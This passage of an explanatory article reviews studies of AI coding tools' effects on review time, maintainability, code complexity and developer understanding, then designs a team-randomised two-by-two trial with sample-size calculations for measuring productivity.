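4. Automated tests and checks run, and RADAR merges the change if it passes.

The default threshold for human-written changes is stricter and admits only the 5% with the lowest risk scores. By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed about 535,000 changes and merged about 332,000 of them.

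The median time in review was 35% lower for RADAR's changes than for changes that people reviewed. Adams and colleagues also report that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%". A time can't fall by more than 100%, so they may mean that human-reviewed changes took several times as long.

They compare how review times changed for the two kinds of change as RADAR's coverage grew, which they call a "difference in differences style comparison". They didn't assign changes to RADAR at random or publish the full statistical model, and they call the results observational. Selection is a serious problem because RADAR picks the simplest changes, which people would presumably also have reviewed quickly, so the 35% could overstate the saving.

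The safety figures have the same weakness. Developers reversed RADAR's changes a third as often as other changes, and RADAR's changes caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. But RADAR is designed to select changes that rarely cause incidents, so a low rate doesn't show that removing the human reviewer was harmless. Better evidence comes from Meta's experts, who examined every incident and judged that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them, though they were judging their own company's system with hindsight. Meta could get a much better answer by sending a random few percent of eligible changes to human reviewers anyway, then comparing the two groups' review times and later incidents.

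Interference could also make RADAR look less useful than it is. In the invented queue, suppose automation takes 10 of the 45 weekly pull requests. The other 35 then spend a third of a day in review instead of a full day. RADAR has sped up the human-reviewed changes too, so comparing them with the automated ones misses part of its benefit. The gain would be smaller if the remaining changes were harder and took longer to review. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that such queue effects may have influenced their results.

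### Handing the code to another developer

Extra review time shows up within days, but poor code may not slow a maintainer until years later. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested for this effect sooner by having a new set of developers extend the code during the experiment. The study recruited 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, and collected data in late 2024 and early 2025.

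In the first phase, 76 people added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes. The 39 who used AI assistants had a median time 30.7% shorter than the 37 who didn't. The researchers didn't randomise this phase, because they gave AI only to people who preferred working with it. The group without AI had more advanced Java developers and fewer beginners, which would tend to make AI look less useful than it was. But people who like AI tools may also gain the most from them.

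In the second phase, a randomised trial, Borg and colleagues gave each of 75 new developers a randomly chosen finished solution from the first phase and asked them to extend it without AI.

| Outcome when the new developer extended the code | Code written with AI | Code written without AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | 0.56 |
| Maintainability score (out of 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 | 0.24 |
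| Code covered by automated tests | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The AI-assisted code was, if anything, quicker to extend, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes less to 38 minutes more. An extra 38 minutes would make the second developer 22% slower. In the earlier example, AI saves two hours on a ten-hour change. If the next ten-hour change to the same code took 22% longer, the team would lose 2.2 hours, slightly more than it had saved.

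The researchers had planned for 128 people in this phase of the trial but had 75. With 75, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a large difference, of about two thirds of a standard deviation, but only a 17% chance of detecting a small one, of a fifth of a standard deviation. The researchers also estimated the probability that code from regular AI users was faster to extend. It was 76% under neutral starting assumptions and below 40% under pessimistic ones, so the data haven't settled whether that code was faster to extend.

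The times were also noisy. Nearly half of participants took breaks, so Borg and colleagues asked them to estimate their working time to the nearest half hour. The instructions deliberately did not specify how much to tidy up, and participants interpreted them very differently. One participant spent about 13 hours on the second task, while another reported that the code changes themselves took less than five minutes.

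The result is encouraging for ordinary, supervised use of 2024 tools, on one small application and one round of changes. It is weaker evidence about the risk that AI will produce far more code to maintain. In the first phase, four people with AI each added more than 2,000 lines, one of them 10,788, while nobody without AI added more than 660. The maintainability score is an average over the files, so it can stay high while the amount of code grows.

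### Code quality after agents arrive

Larger projects have more room for problems to accumulate. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) studied open-source projects that began accepting pull requests from coding agents, mostly in spring and summer 2025. It matched each one to similar projects that hadn't adopted agents and compared how the two groups changed from month to month.

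They measured quality with SonarQube, a program that scans code automatically. It counts warnings about likely problems and scores cognitive complexity. This score rises with nested loops and branches and is meant to reflect how hard the code is to follow. The estimates adjust for project size. The bracketed 95% confidence intervals in the table are calculated from the published standard errors.

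| Change after adopting agents | 401 projects with no earlier sign of AI tools | 117 projects that already used AI code editors |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% (+23% to +51%) | +3% (−14% to +23%) |
| Lines added | +77% (+44% to +116%) | −6% (−35% to +36%) |
| Warnings | +18% (+7% to +29%) | +19% (−5% to +49%) |
| Cognitive complexity | +35% (+20% to +51%) | +43% (+14% to +79%) |

In projects that already used AI editors, code became more complex with no detectable increase in output. This is bad for maintainers, but the second column is based on few projects and only 73 matched comparisons.

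Complexity in those projects was already significantly higher than in the comparison group two months before the first recorded agent pull request. Agarwal and colleagues call such early differences concerning. The adopters may have been following a different trend anyway, or developers may have been using agents before the first recorded pull request. The researchers found that complexity rose by roughly a fifth among the 401 projects, but with this design they can't be sure how much of the rise the agents caused.

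The warnings and complexity scores are also only stand-ins for what maintainers care about. The study didn't measure how long developers took to work on the more complex code, so a 35% rise in the score can't be converted into hours. Borg and colleagues did time developers and found no detectable slowdown, but they tested only a single small feature that people had written with 2024 assistants. The two results are compatible if the slowdown builds up over months, or if agents working more independently write more complex code than a developer accepting suggestions.

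Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, reanalysed the same projects to see whether some teams avoided the damage. They split the projects by whether the team had saved instructions for AI tools, such as a list of coding rules, alongside the code. Among projects with no earlier AI tools, complexity rose by 53% in those without instructions and by 27% in those with them. Warnings rose by 24% and 14% respectively.

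The evidence that a few pages of rules halve the problem is weak. Given the published standard errors, the gap between 53% and 27% could easily be due to chance. Teams that write down their rules may also be more careful in general, or use better models. And fewer than 4% of the projects with no earlier AI tools had saved any instructions before the month they adopted agents, so most wrote them while quality was changing or afterwards. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis to test. A randomised test would only require giving some teams a starter file of rules.

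They also summarise a study by Xu and colleagues, which found that AI-assisted code needed more rework to meet a project's standards and that the burden fell mainly on experienced core developers. Timing only the code's author is especially likely to miss this extra work, because it often falls on someone else.

### What authors no longer know about their code

Maintenance also gets harder if the person who submitted the code never understood it. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, mostly junior engineers learned a new library, Trio, with or without AI. Those with AI averaged about 50% on a quiz, compared with about 65% for those without it, according to The Decoder. The gap was widest on the debugging questions, Engineer's Codex reports. That is worrying for review, because reviewers need the same skill to check AI-written code that uses the library.

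The gap was 0.74 standard deviations. With 26 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.8 or more, and the confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3. The loss is probably real, but small studies that reach statistical significance tend to overstate effect sizes. The quiz came straight after the task, so it can't show whether the engineers with AI would have caught up after a few weeks of using the library.

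*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested how well 55 programming students remembered code they had submitted, first immediately after the session and again later. On one task, students with AI finished in 5.9 minutes on average, compared with 11.4 for those without it. Immediately after the session, 85% of the students without AI could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 48% of those with AI. By the later test, the share who couldn't recall any line had risen from 24% to 41% in the AI group and stayed at 4% in the other group. A study of this size can detect differences this wide but not modest ones, and recalling a line isn't the same as being able to fix it.

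How people use the tool seems to matter a great deal. InfoQ (2026) reports that engineers in the Trio trial who asked the AI conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But the engineers chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may just have been keener to learn.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes the same point about other experiments that randomised access to AI but not how people used it. It also describes a trial with the opposite result. Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised 211 people's scores by 0.27 standard deviations on a later test without AI. Most of the gain remained a week later, and it was concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts. An experimenter could separate the effect of the tool from the effect of how people use it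 by randomly assigning some people an assistant that explains but doesn't write code.

It isn't clear how much time developers lose by knowing less about the code. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the agent's better code roughly made up for students' weaker understanding of it. A company that keeps its AI tools might lose even less time, because developers could ask an agent to explain code they have forgotten.

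## An experiment that measures each phase and the whole

None of the experiments described so far both timed every phase of a change and followed it to release. A company could do both in one trial. Suppose it has about 50 teams of five developers, all of whom already use an AI assistant and wouldn't work without one. It has to decide whether to pay for a newer coding agent, for an AI tool that checks pull requests before a colleague does, for both, or for neither.

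### Outcomes to fix before the trial

The main outcome should be the labour hours that everyone, including reviewers, spends on each change from planning until release, plus any spent on repairs in the following 30 days. The company pays for all of these hours. In the first section's example, a tool that halves coding time cuts them from 10 to 8. Customers care more about the time from start to release, but the trial would need far too many changes to detect an effect on it.

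Hours per change can be compared only between similar changes. Before the company assigns any tools, each team should list the changes it plans to make in the next three months, in order of priority, and forecast the hours each will take with the team's present tools. Teams have less reason to hold back tasks than METR's developers did, because everyone keeps an AI tool and each team's whole list falls under one condition. Teams can still do work that isn't on the list, but the company should log it separately, since some of it will be worth little. The trial therefore measures uplift on tasks planned before the company assigned the tools, which usually understates the gain in value.

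The company should also report what share of the changes on each list reaches users. If teams with the new agent get further down their lists and the later changes are harder, the average hours per change will make the agent look worse than it is.

The guardrail metrics could be the time changes spend in review, the share of changes that a person reviews, and the share later reversed. For each one, the company should decide in advance how much worsening it will accept, then require the whole confidence interval to stay within that limit. Finding no significant worsening isn't enough, as Meta's second trial of AI-written fixes showed. A stricter limit requires a larger trial. If a guardrail varies as much as labour does, a trial just large enough to detect a fall in labour from 10 hours to 8 can rule out only rises of about 25% or more in the guardrail. Ruling out a rise of 10% takes more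 than five times as many changes.

### A timestamp at every phase boundary

| Phase | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and reading code | A developer takes the issue | The developer first edits code for it or instructs an agent to |
| Coding and testing | That first edit or instruction | The pull request opens |
| Waiting for review | The pull request opens | A person starts reading it |
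| Review and corrections | A person starts reading it | A colleague gives final approval |
| Waiting for release | Final approval | The first customer can use the change |

The trial records one combined time for coding and testing because no event separates them, especially when one agent does both. The company has to decide the other boundaries between phases in advance, including whether review ends at approval or at the merge.

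Standard dashboards leave out the early phases of development. *MetricSynth* (2025), a framework for combining dashboard metrics from several tools, defines lead time as the time from a commit to its deployment, and pull request cycle time as the time from opening to merge. Neither includes planning, or the coding before the first commit, where an agent probably saves the most time.

Timestamps give elapsed time. To measure labour, the company also needs to know when people were actually working on a change. Meta does this with a measure called Diff Authoring Time, or DAT (a "diff" is Meta's name for a pull request). Beller, Park and colleagues (2025), in *What’s DAT?*, describe how it works:

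1. Software on the developer's computer records which application is in front and when the developer stops typing or moving the mouse.
2. The version control program, which stores the history of the code, records every commit.
3. An algorithm credits the active editing time before each commit to that commit.
4. It adds up the time for all the commits that belong to the same diff.

If a developer edits from 9:00 to 9:40, goes for coffee, edits from 10:00 to 10:20 and then commits, the algorithm assigns one hour to the commit. The system times authors and reviewers separately. Some coding tools, such as a page for querying a database, don't record commits, so the algorithm also counts a few minutes spent in them just before a matched editing session.

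To check the measure, Meta's researchers recorded developers' screens for about 20 diffs and compared the recordings with the logs second by second. The logs were more than 90% accurate on average, and where the two disagreed, the video often showed that the algorithm was right. Developers' own estimates for 968 diffs were slightly higher than the logged times, which makes sense because the logs don't capture meetings or whiteboard sketches. Beller and colleagues treat DAT as a minimum.

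The method needs some changes for agents. Meta's exact matching covers code editors and the review tool. Work in a separate terminal window, where developers run many agents, depends on the rougher rule for the last few minutes. A developer who supervises three agents may be reading the output for one change when an agent commits another, and the algorithm would then credit the time to the wrong change. The company can reduce this error by linking each instruction in the agents' logs to a change. Errors between two changes by the same team also cancel out in the team's total hours, which is one reason to compare whole teams.

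Meta has used DAT in a randomised experiment on a non-AI programming tool, a new kind of mock. A mock is a stand-in for a real component, such as a database, that developers use in tests. Meta built a version that lets the editor catch certain mistakes as people type, and automatically switched a random half of the eligible uses to it. Across about 10,000 diffs over three weeks, those that touched only converted files took 14% less authoring time than those that touched only unconverted files.

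The 14% estimate has two weaknesses. The researchers dropped the 22% of diffs that touched both kinds of file. Also, about 18% of all uses were too unusual to convert automatically, and if diffs touching those uses counted as unconverted, the comparison group included harder code and the estimate is too high. In a trial that assigns tools to whole teams, every change falls clearly into one group.

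Developers also need to know that nobody will use the logs to judge them, or they will change how they work. Meta restricts access to DAT so that managers can't use it in performance reviews.

### Two tools and four groups

Even when developers refuse to work without AI, a company can compare two ways of working with it, such as an old agent and a new one, or AI for coding alone and AI for both coding and review. This doesn't measure AI's total effect on productivity, but the company in the example doesn't need that measurement because it isn't deciding whether to give up AI.

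GitHub introduced an AI reviewer, Copilot Reviewer, in February 2025. It comments on specific lines of code, points out likely bugs and suggests improvements, before or alongside a human reviewer. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) treats that launch as a natural experiment. But studying an AI reviewer alone can't show whether it has a larger effect once developers write code faster.

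A two-by-two design can measure the effect on each phase and on the whole workflow. The company assigns a quarter of its teams to each combination of coding tool and review method. Suppose, as in the earlier queue example, that reviewers can handle 50 pull requests a week. They receive 40 with the present assistant and would receive 60 with the new agent. An AI reviewer would raise their capacity to 70.

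| Pull requests reviewed per week | Colleagues review alone | AI checks first, then a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Present assistant | 40 | 40 |
| New agent | 50 | 60 |

The new agent adds 10 pull requests a week when colleagues review alone and 20 when AI helps them review. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, here 10. A positive interaction is a sign of a bottleneck, because speeding up one phase raises output more when the next phase can keep up. If review weren't limiting output, the interaction would be zero. A negative interaction would suggest that the tools do some of the same work, for instance if the new agent already fixes errors that the AI reviewer would catch.

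In this example, a company that tested the AI reviewer alone would conclude it was useless, and one that tested the agent alone would find half of the agent's potential benefit.

The company can estimate all of this with one regression:

log T = α + β₁A + β₂R + β₃(A × R) + γ log F + ε

T is the hours a change took and F is the team's forecast. A is 1 for teams with the new agent and 0 for the others, and R is defined the same way for the AI reviewer. β₁ is the agent's effect when colleagues review alone, β₂ is the AI reviewer's effect with the present assistant, and β₃ is the interaction between the agent and the AI reviewer. The standard errors must account for the similarity between changes by the same team.

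A small interaction in hours isn't evidence of a bottleneck. If the agent saves two hours of coding and the AI reviewer saves one hour of review, a ten-hour change takes seven hours with both. Hours saved in separate phases add, as in Amdahl's law, so the total saving is 30%, but multiplying the separate savings of 20% and 10% gives 28%. The regression would therefore show an interaction of about 3% although neither tool affects the other. A review queue also mostly adds waiting time rather than labour, so the company should run the same regression on how long changes wait for review and on each team's output.

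Statisticians disagree about what to report from such a trial. According to *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026), statisticians in the tradition begun by Ronald Fisher and Frank Yates average each tool's effect over both settings of the other. In the table, the agent's average effect is 15 pull requests and the AI reviewer's is 5. Every team contributes to both averages, so one set of teams is enough to estimate both effects. Fisher also argued that a result obtained under varied conditions applies more widely.

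Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2019), in *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, object that such an average often isn't an effect anyone wants to know. In the table, for example, no team gains 15 pull requests. The researchers found 27 experiments of this type in leading economics journals, of which 19 left the interaction out of their main analysis. When the researchers added it to those with public data, 29 of 55 significant effects were no longer significant. Testing the interaction and dropping it if it isn't significant doesn't help, because few experiments are large enough to detect it.

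Muralidharan and colleagues recommend leaving out the group that gets both treatments if researchers care only about each treatment's separate effect. The company in the example might buy both tools, so it needs that group. It should always keep the interaction in the regression and describe the average effects as averages.

### Who gets which tools

The company could assign tools by change, developer or team. Beller and colleagues recommend assigning by change when developers would hardly notice the switch, such as a new language model behind the same assistant. This doesn't suit tools that require different ways of working, because developers can't change how they work from one pull request to the next. Assigning by developer solves that problem, but developers on the same team share reviewers, so neither design can measure the effect on the whole workflow.

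The company should therefore assign whole teams. It can use past reviews to identify teams that often review each other's work, and treat them as one. Walwyn and colleagues describe a similar approach in a British blood transfusion programme, which assigned about 130 hospital trusts to four combinations of feedback reports and staff support because the researchers thought feedback and support might interact.

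A two-stage design randomly sets the share of developers in each team who get the new tool, say none, half or all, and then randomly picks the individuals. It can show how much developers without the tool lose when their colleagues have it, such as the doubled review time in the earlier queue example. *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2017) shows that the more the shares vary, the less precisely a trial of the same size measures the tool's overall effect. A World Bank blog post about the research explains that splitting people equally among the possible groups isn't necessarily best, and the researchers offer free software for the calculation. The design suits a company that plans to buy licences for only some developers. The company in the example would buy them for everyone, so it is better to compare teams where everyone has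 the tool with teams where no one does.

In a staggered rollout, every team eventually gets the tool, in random order. Medical researchers call this a stepped wedge. In the standard version, no group has the treatment in the first period and every group has it in the last (*Model-assisted analysis of covariance estimators for stepped wedge cluster randomized experiments*, 2023). Managers may accept this design more readily than a trial that leaves some teams out. If the tool has lasting effects, the best schedule starts with a few teams and adds more towards the end (Xiong and Athey, *Optimal Experimental Design for Staggered Rollouts*, 2019).

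Staggered rollouts can mislead when a tool's effect changes over time. Suppose team A gets the agent in January and saves 10% of its time through March and 30% in April. Team B gets it in April and saves 10%. From March to April, team A improves by 20 points and team B by 10, so comparing them would suggest that the agent made team B worse. The usual regression, with a constant for each team and each period, makes some comparisons like this. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) simulates 5,000 teams whose problems with AI fade over several months, and includes this regression because it gives biased results in such cases. The simulation also tests a method that compares adopters only with teams that never adopt. In a randomised rollout, teams still waiting for the tool can be the comparison group instead.

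Testing two tools in a staggered rollout is harder. *Power Analysis for Stepped Wedge Trials with Two Treatments* (2020) finds that a trial detects an interaction between the treatments best when some groups start with neither, then get one, and get both fairly early.

The company could also run a switchback, which moves whole teams back and forth between tools in random order, perhaps every two weeks. This avoids interference because everyone on a team has the same tool at the same time. But a change that takes 40 working hours to reach users often starts under one tool and finishes under another, so the first tool's effect carries over into the next period. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) shows that with carryover, halving the error of a standard switchback takes a trial eight times as long, rather than four. Ignoring the first part of each period recovers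 most of the lost precision, but dropping the first week of every two would throw away half the data.

*Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) also warns that switchback trials produce many observations but few independent assignments. A team that switches every two weeks for 12 weeks may log hundreds of events, but it has only six random assignments. According to *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024), the design may be unsuitable when carryover is large, switching is expensive or the system changes quickly. All three conditions probably apply to coding agents. An AI reviewer is easier to turn on and off, but the queue from one period still carries over into the next.

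The company should keep each team in one group for the whole trial. Nobody loses a tool they rely on, so the company has less reason to stagger the rollout. Teams could spend four weeks getting used to their tools, followed by eight weeks of measurement. A longer trial would be better because early gains may fade. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found no clear sign that the gains from Microsoft's agents faded over about four months, but they cite a study of open-source projects in which an early gain from Cursor faded within a few months. However, comparison teams may demand the new tool long before then, as Microsoft's Copilot trial showed. The company should log which tools people actually use but compare the groups as assigned.

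### Sample sizes

The earlier rule of thumb, n = 16 × σ² / δ², also gives the number of changes needed per group to detect an effect of size δ. The calculations below use 15.7 instead of 16, which is more exact for an 80% chance of detecting the effect with a two-sided test at the 5% level. They also assume that σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm of time, is 1, so about two thirds of changes take between 0.37 and 2.7 times as long as the typical one. The example change now comes from a company where the new agent halves the coding time still needed with the present assistant.

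| What the company measures | Present assistant | New agent | Changes needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 4 hours | 2 hours | 33 |
| Everyone's labour | 10 hours | 8 hours | 315 |
| Start of work to release | 40 hours | 38 hours | About 6,000 |

Detecting the two hours from start to release takes about 180 times as many changes as detecting them in coding.

These numbers are right only if every change is independent, which isn't true when the company assigns whole teams. Some teams work on old, difficult code, so all their changes take longer. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in time that comes from differences between teams. With m changes per team, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If each of a team's five developers finishes one listed change a week for eight weeks, m is 40. With ρ = 0.1 the factor is 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9, so 315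 changes per group become about 1,544, which takes 39 teams, or 195 developers, per group.

Collecting more changes from the same teams hardly reduces the number of teams needed. With 100 changes per team, the trial still needs 35 teams per group, and no number of changes could reduce that below 32.

The correlation of 0.1 is a guess, and the real figure may be much higher for some outcomes. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, studied how long agents' pull requests took to be merged or closed in 392 public repositories. About 39% of the variation came from differences between repositories, even after accounting for features such as the size of the change. With a correlation of 0.39, the factor is 16 and the required sample rises from 6,000 changes per group to about 97,000. Repositories aren't teams, but the company shouldn't expect to measure a 5% effect on elapsed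 time.

The trial could still detect a bottleneck. In the earlier queue, a modest rise in pull requests doubled the time in review. Even at a correlation of 0.39, the trial needs only about 14 teams per group to detect a doubling if σ is 1. Waiting times probably vary more than that. In Russo's data, most merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes, while those that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. If σ is 2, the trial needs 53 teams per group. That is still far fewer than it would need to detect the effect on total elapsed time, so the company should record a timestamp at every phase boundary.

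### Using records from before the trial

The company can run the trial with fewer teams if it starts logging hours before the trial begins. If teams that were slow before the trial tend to be slow during it, the analysis can use their earlier hours to predict and subtract some of the variation between teams. To do this, the regression includes each team's average hours before the trial. The number of teams needed is then multiplied by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between a team's average before the trial and its average during it.

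Suppose the company has data on 40 earlier changes from each team. If the differences between teams are perfectly stable, r is 0.82 and the trial needs 13 teams per group instead of 39. If team differences in the two periods have a correlation of only 0.8, r is 0.65 and the trial needs 23 teams per group. The company should add a few more teams, because the formula slightly underestimates the number needed when there are few teams. It can also sort teams into sets of four with similar past hours and randomly assign one team from each set to each combination of tools.

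The table shows how many teams in total the two-by-two trial needs to detect the fall from 10 hours to 8. The last column assumes the correlation of 0.8.

| Question about the new agent | Teams without earlier records | Teams with earlier records |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect across both ways of reviewing | 80 | 48 |
| Effect when colleagues review alone | 156 | 92 |
| Interaction with AI review, if as large as the agent's own effect | 312 | 180 |
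| Interaction with AI review, if half as large | 1,236 | 712 |

A company with 50 teams can therefore answer only the first question with any confidence. The interaction needs so many teams because it is a difference between two differences, each with its own error. Muralidharan and colleagues calculate that if the true interaction is half the smallest effect a trial can reliably detect, a statistically significant estimate will be about two and a half times too large on average. The waiting times in each group are better evidence of a bottleneck than such an estimate.

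The experiment also has too few teams to detect the AI reviewer's effect on total labour. If the AI cuts a two-hour review to one hour, total labour falls by only 10%, and detecting that without earlier records takes 173 teams per group. But review time itself halves, and detecting that from the reviewers' logs would take about as many teams as measuring the agent's effect on coding.

Even the first row may be too hopeful, because comparing two AI tools usually gives a smaller effect than comparing AI with no AI. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) compares models in developers' actual work, with the result its title describes. If the new agent saves half an hour of the ten hours instead of two, the effect is 5%, and the company again needs about 6,000 changes per group before allowing for teams. Before the trial, the company should calculate the smallest saving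 that would pay for the licences. If 50 teams can't detect a saving that small, the trial can still protect the company from an expensive mistake, but it can't show that the tool is worth buying.

### What a smaller company can still learn

A company with five developers can't run this trial, but it can measure the coding phase. If it can switch models behind the same interface, it can randomly assign a model to each change and log active coding time. At one change per developer per week, it would have the 66 changes it needs in about three months.

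Such a trial would measure a doubling of coding speed only roughly, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 to 3.2. The company can then use Amdahl's law to estimate the effect on total labour. If coding takes 40% of the hours, the whole job speeds up by a factor of between 1.08 and 1.38, which is a useful range for deciding whether to pay for a tool. This estimate assumes that the rest of the work takes the same time, so the company should also log how long colleagues spend reviewing each change. On a ten-hour task, doubling coding speed saves two hours, but only one if review takes an extra hour when the new model wrote the code.

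Adjusting for forecasts as accurate as those in METR's first trial would also help, removing about a third of the variation and reducing the changes the company needs per group from 33 to about 22.

Beller and colleagues suggest that teams with little data measure something the tool affects more directly than time, such as the number of successful searches for a search tool, and rely on earlier evidence that this measure correlates with time saved. For an AI reviewer, the measure could be the share of its comments that code authors act on. That share is easy to count, but it is weak evidence of time saved unless someone has already shown the link. In Meta's first trial of AI-written fixes, for example, code authors used the fixes but reviewers lost time.

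Several small companies could also run the same trial and combine their results. They would need to agree on the phase boundaries, the outcomes and the analysis, and each would assign its own teams at random. Ten companies with five teams each would have as many teams as the company in the example. Teams from different companies would probably differ more than teams within one company, but comparing teams only within each company would remove most of that difference.
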